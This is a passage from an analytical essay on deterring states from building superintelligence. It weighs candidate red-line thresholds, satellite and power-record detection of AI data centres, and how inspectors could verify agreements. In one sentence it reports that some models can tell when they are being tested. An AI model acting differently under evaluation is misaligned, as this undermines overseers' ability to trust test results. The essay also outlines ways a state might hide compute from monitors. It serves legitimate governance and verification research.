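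Professional forecasters expect a smaller acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked them whether six years of AI progress, equal to that made between 2018 and 2024, might soon take only two. They put the chance at 18 percent if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That would be a threefold acceleration, far less than Chan and colleagues' tenfold. A would have ample time to detect it, although a state that made six years of progress in two would be four years ahead of a rival that kept to the old pace.

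A rival may also reach the threshold gradually. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic measured this itself, and Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far fall short of what an intelligence explosion would need. A gradual approach gives A more warning, but no obvious date from which to count. The rival can move towards full automation in steps so small that none of them seems to justify an attack, which Abecassis calls salami slicing. A's critical time may have run out by the time the combined progress is obvious.

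Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could use the same transparency measures to enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. If B still needed six months to finish after crossing the earlier line and two weeks after crossing the later one, monthly checks would detect 99 percent of violations of the earlier line before B finished, but only 31 percent of violations of the later one. A government that needed two weeks to respond would still detect nearly 99 percent of violations of the earlier line in time to act, but none of the later one.

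## Which AI activities could serve as an observable threshold

An earlier threshold gives A more time only if A can tell when B crosses it, which depends on what the threshold forbids. A rule about buildings and a rule about how researchers work may be meant to prevent the same danger, but A would have very different evidence of whether B had broken each one.

### Four tests

A threshold can support a sabotage threat if it passes four tests:

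- Crossing it leaves a trace that A can pick up, whether by satellite, espionage or inspection.
- The trace appears early enough for A to respond within the critical time.
- Permitted activity does not leave the same trace, so that A rarely attacks complying projects by mistake.
- B cannot cheaply remove or fake the trace once it knows what A is looking for.

The last test is the hardest, because B will choose whichever route A watches least well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's large-scale AI work, concludes that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it where monitoring is weakest. Suppose A notices 90 percent of forbidden projects in large data centres but only 20 percent of those spread over small ones. If B can use either, A's detection probability is 20 percent. A does somewhat better if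 hiding the project makes it slower or more expensive for B.

### A limit on training compute

A compute threshold would forbid any training run above a set number of operations. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the large runs that produce a new base model could be relatively easy for rivals to sabotage, but rivals might get no early warning of a small amount of post-training, which is further training that improves an existing model.

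A can't count B's operations from outside. It can see at most how much computing capacity B has, and must guess how B uses it. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. At peak speed, a training run of that size would occupy about 390,000 H100-equivalents for a month, or about 32,000 for a year. B can therefore use a site one-twelfth the size by training for a year instead of a month, although A then has a year to find it. B can also claim that the chips are serving customers, which A could not disprove without access to the site or its records.

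The limit also goes out of date as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, A would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level within three years. Nobody knows the real rate in advance.

### A cap on chips or power

A cap on the chips in a data centre, or on the electricity it may draw, applies to the equipment itself. B has to build and power a data centre before running anything in it, so A can see signs of a violation early. A doesn't need to know what the chips are doing, because an oversized site breaks the rule whatever its purpose. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China was stockpiling chips for a cloud service. Under a cap on chips, the American alarm would be correct, and China would have to give up some of the service.

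B could get around the cap by spreading its chips across many sites. If the cap applied to each site, B could build fifty sites just below it and link them. If the cap applied to the whole country, A would have to find every site, including the small ones.

The great powers also have large data centres already. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that states could dismantle some data centres and chip plants, as the naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But it warns that once AI systems can automate AI research, a state might break out quickly even with little compute. States might then have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones, which looks difficult to verify. A cap agreed before such systems exist would therefore be much more useful than one agreed afterwards.

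### A measured capability

A threshold could instead be a level of capability, such as the ability to carry out a highly sophisticated cyberattack. The international debate on red lines is mostly about thresholds of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the debate as putting the burden on developers to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a given dangerous capability. AI companies have also set their own capability thresholds, which are supposed to trigger safety measures (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

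Both approaches rely on the developer's cooperation, and a rival state can test only the models it can access. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy mostly cited competition and the shortage of chips. One expected companies to sell weaker models derived from the ones they kept. In that case, A's tests of B's public models would show only a lower bound on B's capabilities. The sample was small and not random, and other participants thought that companies need revenue too much to withhold their best models.

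Even with access, A would learn of the capability late, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and that some models can tell when they are being tested. Scher concludes that a test result can justify further investigation but is not conclusive.

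The companies can also be surprised by their own models' capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company found preliminary evidence on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. It was already running experiments with the model, which it then moved to more secure systems. A rival with a threshold at that capability would have depended on OpenAI to discover and announce the crossing.

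### Intelligence recursion

*Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates a recursion with a developer that runs 10,000 copies of an AI system, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies would do the work of a million human researchers. From outside, their data centre might look like one that runs a chatbot.

Research can also need little hardware. Scher reports a finding by Peter Barnett, a fellow researcher at MIRI, that developers worked out around half of the new methods behind the leading AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total. Eight such chips could do that much computing in about 35 hours at peak speed. A cluster of eight has 1/1,250 as many chips as the 10,000-chip facility that outsiders can detect, and Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

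Despite this finding, B may be unable to run a whole recursion in secret. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers must test them at scale, where A has a better chance of noticing. A recursion would also need chips to run the AI researchers, though Scher thinks relatively few.

People might be A's best source of information about secret projects. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to advancing the most capable AI, and he thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find such projects. But once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only compute, so a recursion removes many of the people from whom A might have heard about it.

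It is also hard to tell AI-assisted research from fully autonomous research, even from inside a company. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, which suggests that AI already does most of the work. Yet people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, so people still seem to direct the work. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

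The other main published measure is Anthropic's automation index, the source of the 26 percent figure for August 2026. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* explains that outsiders can't produce such a figure because public benchmarks can show what a model can do, but only evidence from inside the companies shows how much AI speeds up AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the essay also calls for a verifiable way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development worldwide.

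A rival cannot independently check either company's figures, and a threat of sabotage would make those figures less reliable. Some sceptics interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that the leading companies already have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. If a high figure could bring an attack, a company or its government would have reason to publish a low figure or none at all.

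Activity can also change a lot without changing the total use of compute. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the compute it gave to experiments with models of that class fell by 59 percent. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. Total compute for the reinforcement-learning work (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. An outsider measuring the electricity these experiments used would probably have missed the change.

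The table compares the four candidates from the point of view of a rival without access to B's sites.

| Threshold | Leaves a trace | Early enough | Distinct from ordinary activity | Hard to disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute limit | Only through the capacity that large runs need | Yes for long runs, no for post-training | No, the same chips can serve customers | No, B can train slowly or build on an existing model |
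| Cap on chips or power | Yes for large sites | Yes, construction comes first | Yes, because size itself is the violation | Partly, B can use many small sites |
| Measured capability | Only if A can test the model | No, the model must already exist | Partly, tests are only indicative | No, B can keep its best model private |
| Intelligence recursion | Little outside the laboratory | Doubtful | No, it differs from assisted research by degrees | No, B controls the evidence |

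### Arnold's four objections

In his essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that observation under MAIM faces four problems, one of which is that MAIM relies too much on chips, compute and data centres as signs of progress. New algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and developed with much less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts. Senior officials from two American administrations said that it had surprised them. This is good evidence that a state watching hardware can misjudge a rival's progress, but weaker evidence that a rival could leap ahead on little hardware, because R1 brought DeepSeek closer to the leading American companies but did not put it ahead of them.

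Arnold also worries about sudden progress. If a breakthrough could come faster than A can confirm it, A must either wait for better information or attack on the information it has. B knows this and may attack first, which gives A a reason to attack even earlier. A cap on equipment offers some protection against very fast progress because B still has to build the equipment at an ordinary pace, while a threshold inside the laboratory offers none.

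Dispersed development is harder to monitor. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, each decentralised to some degree, and several more in allied European countries. He thinks China currently has the easier task, because American laboratories have lax security while China's closed political system makes its firms harder to infiltrate. The United States' one advantage is that leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models. The same threshold may therefore be observable in only one direction. If China can see an American recursion but the United States can't see a Chinese one, the threat restrains only the Americans.

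Arnold's remaining objection is that an agent who can check whether B has started a recursion can probably also steal the methods, so B may treat A's monitoring as an attempt to win the race. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow tolerated some of each other's spying, but failed missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation. B may also spread false information to appear less advanced than it is. In the basic inspection game, the risk of a crisis adds to the cost of a check, and doubling that cost would double B's violation rate from 1.6 to 3.1 percent.

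Arnold still regards MAIM as a necessary starting point. He wants states to watch more kinds of evidence and to set clear thresholds for action.

### The conditions in the MIRI essay

Abecassis's essay for MIRI gives seven conditions for successful deterrence. Four of them concern the threat and the state it is aimed at: A must be able and willing to respond, the threatened cost must outweigh B's gain, and B must take costs and benefits into account. The other three concern the red line:

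- B cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
- A can monitor the line.
- A can communicate the line clearly.

The condition that B cannot avoid crossing the threshold is separate from the four monitoring tests above, because B might be able to build superintelligence without crossing even a perfectly visible threshold. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect this to happen with any threshold based on large data centres, because better algorithms, better chips and better ways of training across scattered sites will eventually make such data centres unnecessary. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI development for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

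Recursion has the opposite problem. If it is the only quick route to superintelligence, B can't get there quickly without crossing the line, but A can hardly see whether B has crossed it. A forecaster whom Field and colleagues interviewed called this an "inherent struggle", saying that the more concrete a red line is, the further it gets from the danger it is supposed to prevent. A line that satellites can monitor will therefore forbid much harmless activity, miss some dangerous activity, or both.

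*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on espionage alone. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to see whether its rival has crossed the threshold, and it needs a credible threat to enforce that threshold to get the inspections. He thinks the state could avoid this problem only by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. He knows of no precedent for this, and states would have reason to resist the blackmail.

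A two-stage threshold might be less drastic. A could announce that it will treat any data centre above a certain size as a violation unless B opens it to inspection. A can see the size without B's help, so inspectors would only need to check what happens inside. B could still use small sites, and it would have to trust A not to use the visits to choose targets.

### Exact and deliberately vague thresholds

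Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't require an exact line drawn in advance. They cite the American threat of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, which rivals seem unwilling to test even though nobody knows exactly what "sufficiently" means. Laws also rely on undefined words such as "reasonable", and people still obey them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague to guide anyone, and give "AGI" as an example. They want states to start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks. If talks fail, a state can use a minor act of sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far.

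These analogies are weaker than they look. Rivals may have left the American power grid alone for reasons unrelated to the nuclear threat. A state that blacks out a city knows it has done something hostile, whereas a company that lets AI systems take over more of its research is doing what its competitors do every day. The word "reasonable" works in law partly because courts publish decisions that show what it means, and no court does this for A and B.

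The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the opposite view from Hendrycks and Khoja and states openly when members may act against a violator, on the grounds that clear incentives make deterrence more effective. A fuller description of acceptable attacks may also prevent abuse. Similarly, in Avenhaus and Okada's inspection game, the inspector gains by telling the inspectee in advance which measurements will raise an alarm.

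A small extension of the inspection game shows how a vague threshold affects B. Suppose B chooses what share of its AI research to automate, and each percentage point is worth 0.2 to B, so full automation is worth 20. If B crosses A's threshold, A stops it with a probability of 0.315, as in the earlier example, and B then loses 40 and gains nothing. B knows these odds and payoffs but may not know where the threshold is. In the last two rows of the table, B considers every point in the range equally likely to be the threshold.

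| What B knows about the line | Share of research B automates | Chance that B crosses the line | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is at 50% | 50% | 0% | 10 |
| It is somewhere from 30% to 70% | 30% | 0% | 6 |
| It is somewhere from 0% to 100% | 59% | 59% | 2.2 |

A moderately vague line works well for A here. B can't tell exactly where compliance ends, so it keeps a margin of safety and automates less than it would under an exact line at the middle of the range. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja. But if B has no idea where the line is, caution helps it little, because even a modest programme might provoke an attack. B then automates more than half its research and will probably cross the line without knowing it. If A could stop violators half the time, B would do best not to automate at all. A would then get more restraint than it asked for, and B would lose nothing by objecting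 to the whole arrangement.

The margin of safety also makes compliance less attractive. Suppose full automation is worth 30 because it would bring superintelligence, while lower levels are worth the same as before. If B ignores the line and automates everything, it now expects 0.685 × 30 − 0.315 × 40, or about 8. B would therefore comply with an exact line, since stopping there gives it 10, but would violate a vague one, since keeping its distance gives it only 6. Ambiguity is useful to A when the temptation is small, but it may defeat the threat when the temptation is large, which is the case MAIM is meant to address.

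These invented numbers suggest that talks between A and B should above all rule out the extremes, so that B knows ordinary AI assistance is safe from sabotage and a fully automated laboratory is not. Drawing a more exact line is worth further effort if B hopes to gain a great deal from superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that B must also believe that A regards AI beyond the line as dangerous enough to fight over. They recall a lesson of the nuclear age, that there is always someone the message doesn't reach.

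The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues were split over red lines for autonomous research, and several would rather not draw a fixed line. Some feared that a line would block useful work if drawn early and be useless if drawn late. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Such reports alone would not deter anyone, but they would give A and B a common set of figures to argue about. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, a year before the two companies published their own figures.

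## What a rival can detect without permission

Of the four candidate thresholds, only a cap on chips or power involves something A could see without access to B's sites, and only if those sites are large. Private analysts already look for such sites with commercial satellite images and public records, so their results give a rough idea of what A could see. An intelligence service should do better, because it has sharper images and informants, but public information doesn't show how much better.

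### The signs of an AI data centre

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, maps the world's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building;
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the side of the building;
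- a substation, which connects the site to the grid and which in China often sits inside a building of its own.

Epoch's analysts usually start from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, and then search images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land and new buildings there, and confirmed the site by comparing it with an Amazon data centre they knew in Indiana. They get further details from the air-quality permits that American data centres normally need because their diesel generators pollute the air. These permits give the number and capacity of the generators, and often the address and owner.

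The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a site can do. Analysts count the fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the power and number of chips inside. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, Epoch estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch believes 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. For example, a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was at first estimated at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts (GW).

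An error of a factor of 1.4 matters if A wants to enforce a cap. Suppose A forbids sites above 100 MW and B builds one of exactly 100 MW. If overestimates are as common as underestimates, A will estimate the site at more than 140 MW one time in ten. If the logarithms of the errors also follow a bell curve, A would have to wait for an estimate of about 184 MW to accuse a complying site only one time in a hundred. B could then build a 150 MW site with only about a 22 percent chance of being accused. Using several sources narrows the error. Epoch had six estimates for each building of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW.

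Satellite images can also correct false statements. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares announcements with such images. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was not close to complete until around August. A rival that believed the announcement would have overestimated Khazna's progress, so such checks can prevent false alarms as well as expose violations.

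In another of the report's cases, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began to remove the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. The photographs could expose the breach because the permit limited the number of turbines, which can be counted from the air.

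FAS finds satellite images more useful for following construction than for watching a finished site. Analysts can see land being cleared and foundations being laid, and before the roof goes on they may be able to estimate how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so under a cap on size, A could have a year or more of warning. Once the site is running, little changes outside except the number of cars.

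### How much outsiders have found

Epoch estimated that the sites on its map held 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. That figure is now out of date. *How to Catch a GPU* applies it to a number of chips, reporting that Epoch had identified facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Jacobs's TechSpot article, *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, appears to invert the figure by giving 15 percent as the share in hidden facilities, which would mean that outsiders had already found 85 percent.

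The share has since risen. Liang (2026) uses Epoch AI's data in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* to put it at about 27 percent for July 2026. Epoch's estimate for 6 November 2026 is 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch now covers 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 GW in total.

The 45 percent figure doesn't measure A's chance of finding a forbidden site. Much of the other 55 percent isn't hidden. Epoch mostly looks for the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so a state with a bigger budget could find more. But the companies on the map weren't trying to hide their sites; many announced them, and some published the number of chips.

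The method also works better in some countries than in others. Most of the sites on Epoch's map are in the United States, where many local governments put permits online, and Epoch notes that rules on publishing permits vary widely around the world. According to Liang, only three of the roughly 60 sites in the July 2026 data were in China. China may have few large sites, or Epoch may find it harder to see them. A government deciding whether to threaten China would need to know which explanation is right.

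### Why detection weakens below 10 megawatts

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, roughly the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents need, as long as nobody is hiding them. A 10 MW site uses arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW, yet its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A building that small with large towers stands out, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

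A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The evidence for the 10 MW figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it recognised all 20 data centres above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The result fits the explanation about cooling, but it can't show exactly where detection begins to fail, because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The perfect score above 10 MW is also inconclusive, because a program that recognised 86 percent of large sites would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

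A program of this kind also needs an image of the right place. FAS doubts that analysts can always find even the largest data centres without knowing roughly where they are, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI says it may be missing many sites below 100 MW. So 10 MW is better understood as the size at which A can recognise a site it is already looking at. A could photograph B's whole territory and have a program search the images, but if the program checked a million ordinary buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, A would have a thousand false leads to check.

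Some large sites lack the usual signs even though nobody designed them to be secret. Epoch notes that the standard Amazon Web Services data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

### Sites that a state tries to hide

If B actively conceals its sites, some with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents may go undetected, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, though it considers a site at the upper end difficult to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state might try to hide a site by building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment looks normal.

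Each option leaves some evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) reports that intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from compressors and fans, but only from nearby, so they can confirm a suspected site but not search a whole country. B could also dampen the vibration. Underwater sites would be hard to detect once running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that their heat would rarely show outside shallow, calm water, that listening works only slightly better, and that satellite images help most during construction and maintenance.

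B also can't hide more chips than it has. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's data, analysts have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attribute another 1.12 million to China. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit for a single country would be lower, but it depends on an accurate count of that country's chips. If A underestimated China's stock by 10 percent, it would overlook about 110,000 chips, eleven times as many as in a site that satellites can usually recognise.

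### Evidence other than photographs

A data centre draws a large and nearly constant amount of electricity, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Smelters, chip plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, so a steady load of 10 MW doesn't identify an AI site. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 MW. And A would need the electricity company's records, which in a rival state it could get only by espionage.

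B could avoid those records by generating its own power. This used to be unusual enough to attract attention, but it is becoming normal. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas-fired capacity that data centres would secure for themselves, about nine times the total power demand of the 96 sites on Epoch's map. Monitoring the grid will therefore miss more sites. But gas turbines have tall exhaust stacks, and the Memphis case shows that people can count them from the air.

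Infrared cameras detect heat, which Wasil and colleagues consider difficult to mask at a large computing site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. According to DataCentreNews UK, the satellite company SatVu says its thermal images have a resolution of 3.5 metres and that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. If the vendor's claims are right, A could tell within hours whether a known site was running, but it still couldn't tell an AI site from a cryptocurrency mine by heat alone.

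Intercepted network traffic is of limited help, because the chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data over cables inside the site. Traffic with the outside world is modest and irregular, and B can stop it by disconnecting the training network.

A can also track purchases and people. Customs records may show chips arriving in a region with no known site to use them, and banks may notice large payments for hardware. Wasil and colleagues point out that B could respond by using shell companies, older chips or chips made domestically.

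Insiders could reveal things that cameras can't, and rewards have brought them forward in other fields. Three whistleblowers received $83 million for helping American regulators win a $415 million settlement in 2016 from the bank Merrill Lynch over its misuse of customers' funds. But someone who reports a secret government project to a foreign power risks far more than a banker who reports to a domestic regulator. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a state could stop its employees from communicating with outsiders.

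### How proposed limits compare with detectable sites

A larger site can break a limit on training compute sooner. If a training run achieves 40 percent of the H100's peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, ten thousand H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three days. The table shows how long sites of different sizes need to reach various limits.

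| Limit on total operations | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Epoch counts operations in a less precise, 8-bit format, which it believes most leading training runs now use. An H100 performs about twice as many of these a second, so using that format would about halve every time in the table.

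Proposals for a strict limit cover most of this range. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two proposals at 10<sup>27</sup>, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, and a third at 10<sup>25</sup> by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the lowest limit, at 10<sup>24</sup>. A site too small for satellites to recognise would need years to break a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, but could break a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> within a month. Even if A recognised a site of 10,000 chips, a three-day run there would probably be over before A next looked.

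The same draft treaty forbids post-training that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100 chips in a container would reach this limit in 29 days. The treaty therefore requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth of the size that satellites reliably detect. States could not enforce that rule by satellite, so the treaty depends on its members to declare their chips and admit inspectors.

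Some proposals also limit speed, meaning the operations a cluster can perform each second. Miotti and colleagues would forbid more than 10<sup>19</sup>, which corresponds to 10,000 H100s at peak speed, and Aguirre would forbid more than 10<sup>20</sup>, or 100,000 H100s. Like a cap on chips, these limits apply to the equipment itself, so a rival without access can check them much more easily. A site above either limit is large enough for A to recognise if B does not try to hide it.

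Better chips will weaken this match, because cooling equipment shows how much heat a site produces, not how much it computes. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site now has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s for 237 MW of power for computing, and projects 904,000 for 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at today's ratio and about 23,000 at the 2028 ratio. Using Epoch's 8-bit count and 40 percent of peak speed, such a site would need almost six months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations at today's ratio and about two months at the 2028 ratio.

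B can't secretly match the largest training runs of its time. Colossus 2, xAI's successor to Colossus, holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 111 times as many as a site at the limit of reliable detection. When it published its map in November 2025, Epoch projected that the largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if current trends held. A secret site with 100,000 would need 25 times as long to do the same work, so a three-month run would take more than six years. B may not need to match these runs if it can improve an existing model or if the research for an intelligence recursion needs relatively few chips.

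### Combining imperfect sources

No single source is reliable against a state that hides its sites, but several together can be. Suppose satellites have a 0.5 chance of revealing a hidden site, power records 0.4 and informants 0.3. If the three are independent, all of them miss the site with probability

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21,

so A detects it with probability 0.79. Wasil and colleagues compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers the holes in the others. *How to Catch a GPU* treats satellite images and power records as independent, because a site that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of electricity.

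Satellites, power records and informants may be independent sources for a typical site, but B decides how hard to hide from all of them at once. Suppose half of the states that build a secret site are careless, and the three sources reveal their sites with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The other half are careful, and each source has only a 0.1 chance of revealing their sites. The averages for the three sources are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which would give A a 79 percent chance of detection if the sources were independent across all sites. If they are independent only within each group, A detects 98.5 percent of the careless states' sites and 27 percent of the careful states' sites, or 63 percent overall. A state that expects its rival to bomb the site will probably be careful, so 27 percent is the more relevant figure.

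Using more sources also raises the rate of false alarms. Suppose the three sources are independent and each wrongly points to a complying state 5 percent of the time. If A acts whenever any one of them reports a violation, it will have a false alarm about 14 percent of the time. If A waits until two agree, this falls to 0.7 percent, but its chance of detecting a violation falls from 79 to 35 percent. In the earlier example, where A responded to half its alarms and 70 percent of its attacks succeeded, A had to detect 57 percent of violations in time. With independent sources, A would meet this requirement by acting on any one report, but not by waiting for two.

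A can reduce the conflict by first using satellites and customs data to find suspicious sites, then using informants or thermal images to confirm the suspicions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that satellite images and open sources will help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites, which a rival can't carry out without permission.

MIRI is more optimistic about combined methods. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers it "highly unlikely" that an evader who spread a training run over many places could keep it secret. But it assumes a pause under MIRI's proposed international agreement, which would put most chips in monitored sites, so an unexplained purchase or power load would stand out. A state that relies on a threat of sabotage would be looking for the same evidence among thousands of lawful data centres.

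### What the outside of a building cannot show

A rival that finds a site learns only a little about its use. Epoch's page on Google's Omaha site gives its computing power to the nearest megawatt but labels the identification of Google DeepMind as its user "speculative". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, often under secret arrangements, and Epoch says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use. Satellites also cannot reliably distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

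Wasil and colleagues suggest that A could use a site's energy use to estimate roughly how many operations it had performed. This might show that the site was too large or had exceeded a limit on total computing. It would not show whether the operations trained a new model, answered customers' questions or ran thousands of automated AI researchers.

Not knowing what a site's chips are doing doesn't weaken a cap on equipment, but it matters a great deal for a limit on training or a ban on recursion. Suppose A believes that 5 percent of its rival B's large sites are doing forbidden work, and that these look the same from outside as the rest. A photograph that shows every fan and generator leaves the probability for any one site at 5 percent. To raise it, A would need an informant inside the site or instruments there that record what the chips are doing, and B would have to allow the instruments.

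## What inspectors could verify inside declared data centres

Suppose B signs an agreement, declares its large data centres and admits A's inspectors. The inspectors learn little from walking between the racks, because a server training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. They need B's account of what the chips did and a way to check it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides the job into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that B's declared uses of its chips are accurate and allowed, and that B ran nothing it did not declare. If B declares that a site spent March answering customers' questions with a certain model, the inspectors must therefore establish that

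- the answers really came from that model;
- the rules allow B to offer it;
- the site did nothing else in March;
- B has no hidden site.

A state could also stay just under the limit on both tasks by doing a little false work in its declared sites and a little more in a hidden one. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit.

### Six layers of evidence

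Baker and colleagues assume the hardest case, in which a government colludes with its own chipmakers, cloud companies and laboratories. They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover both tasks on its own.

The chips can supply the most direct evidence. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software. That software could use a secret key inside the chip to sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which result. This works only if inspectors can trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, which may be B's own companies, and if B can't extract the key from a chip it holds. Such features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair flawed hardware after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000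 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips would withstand a hostile government.

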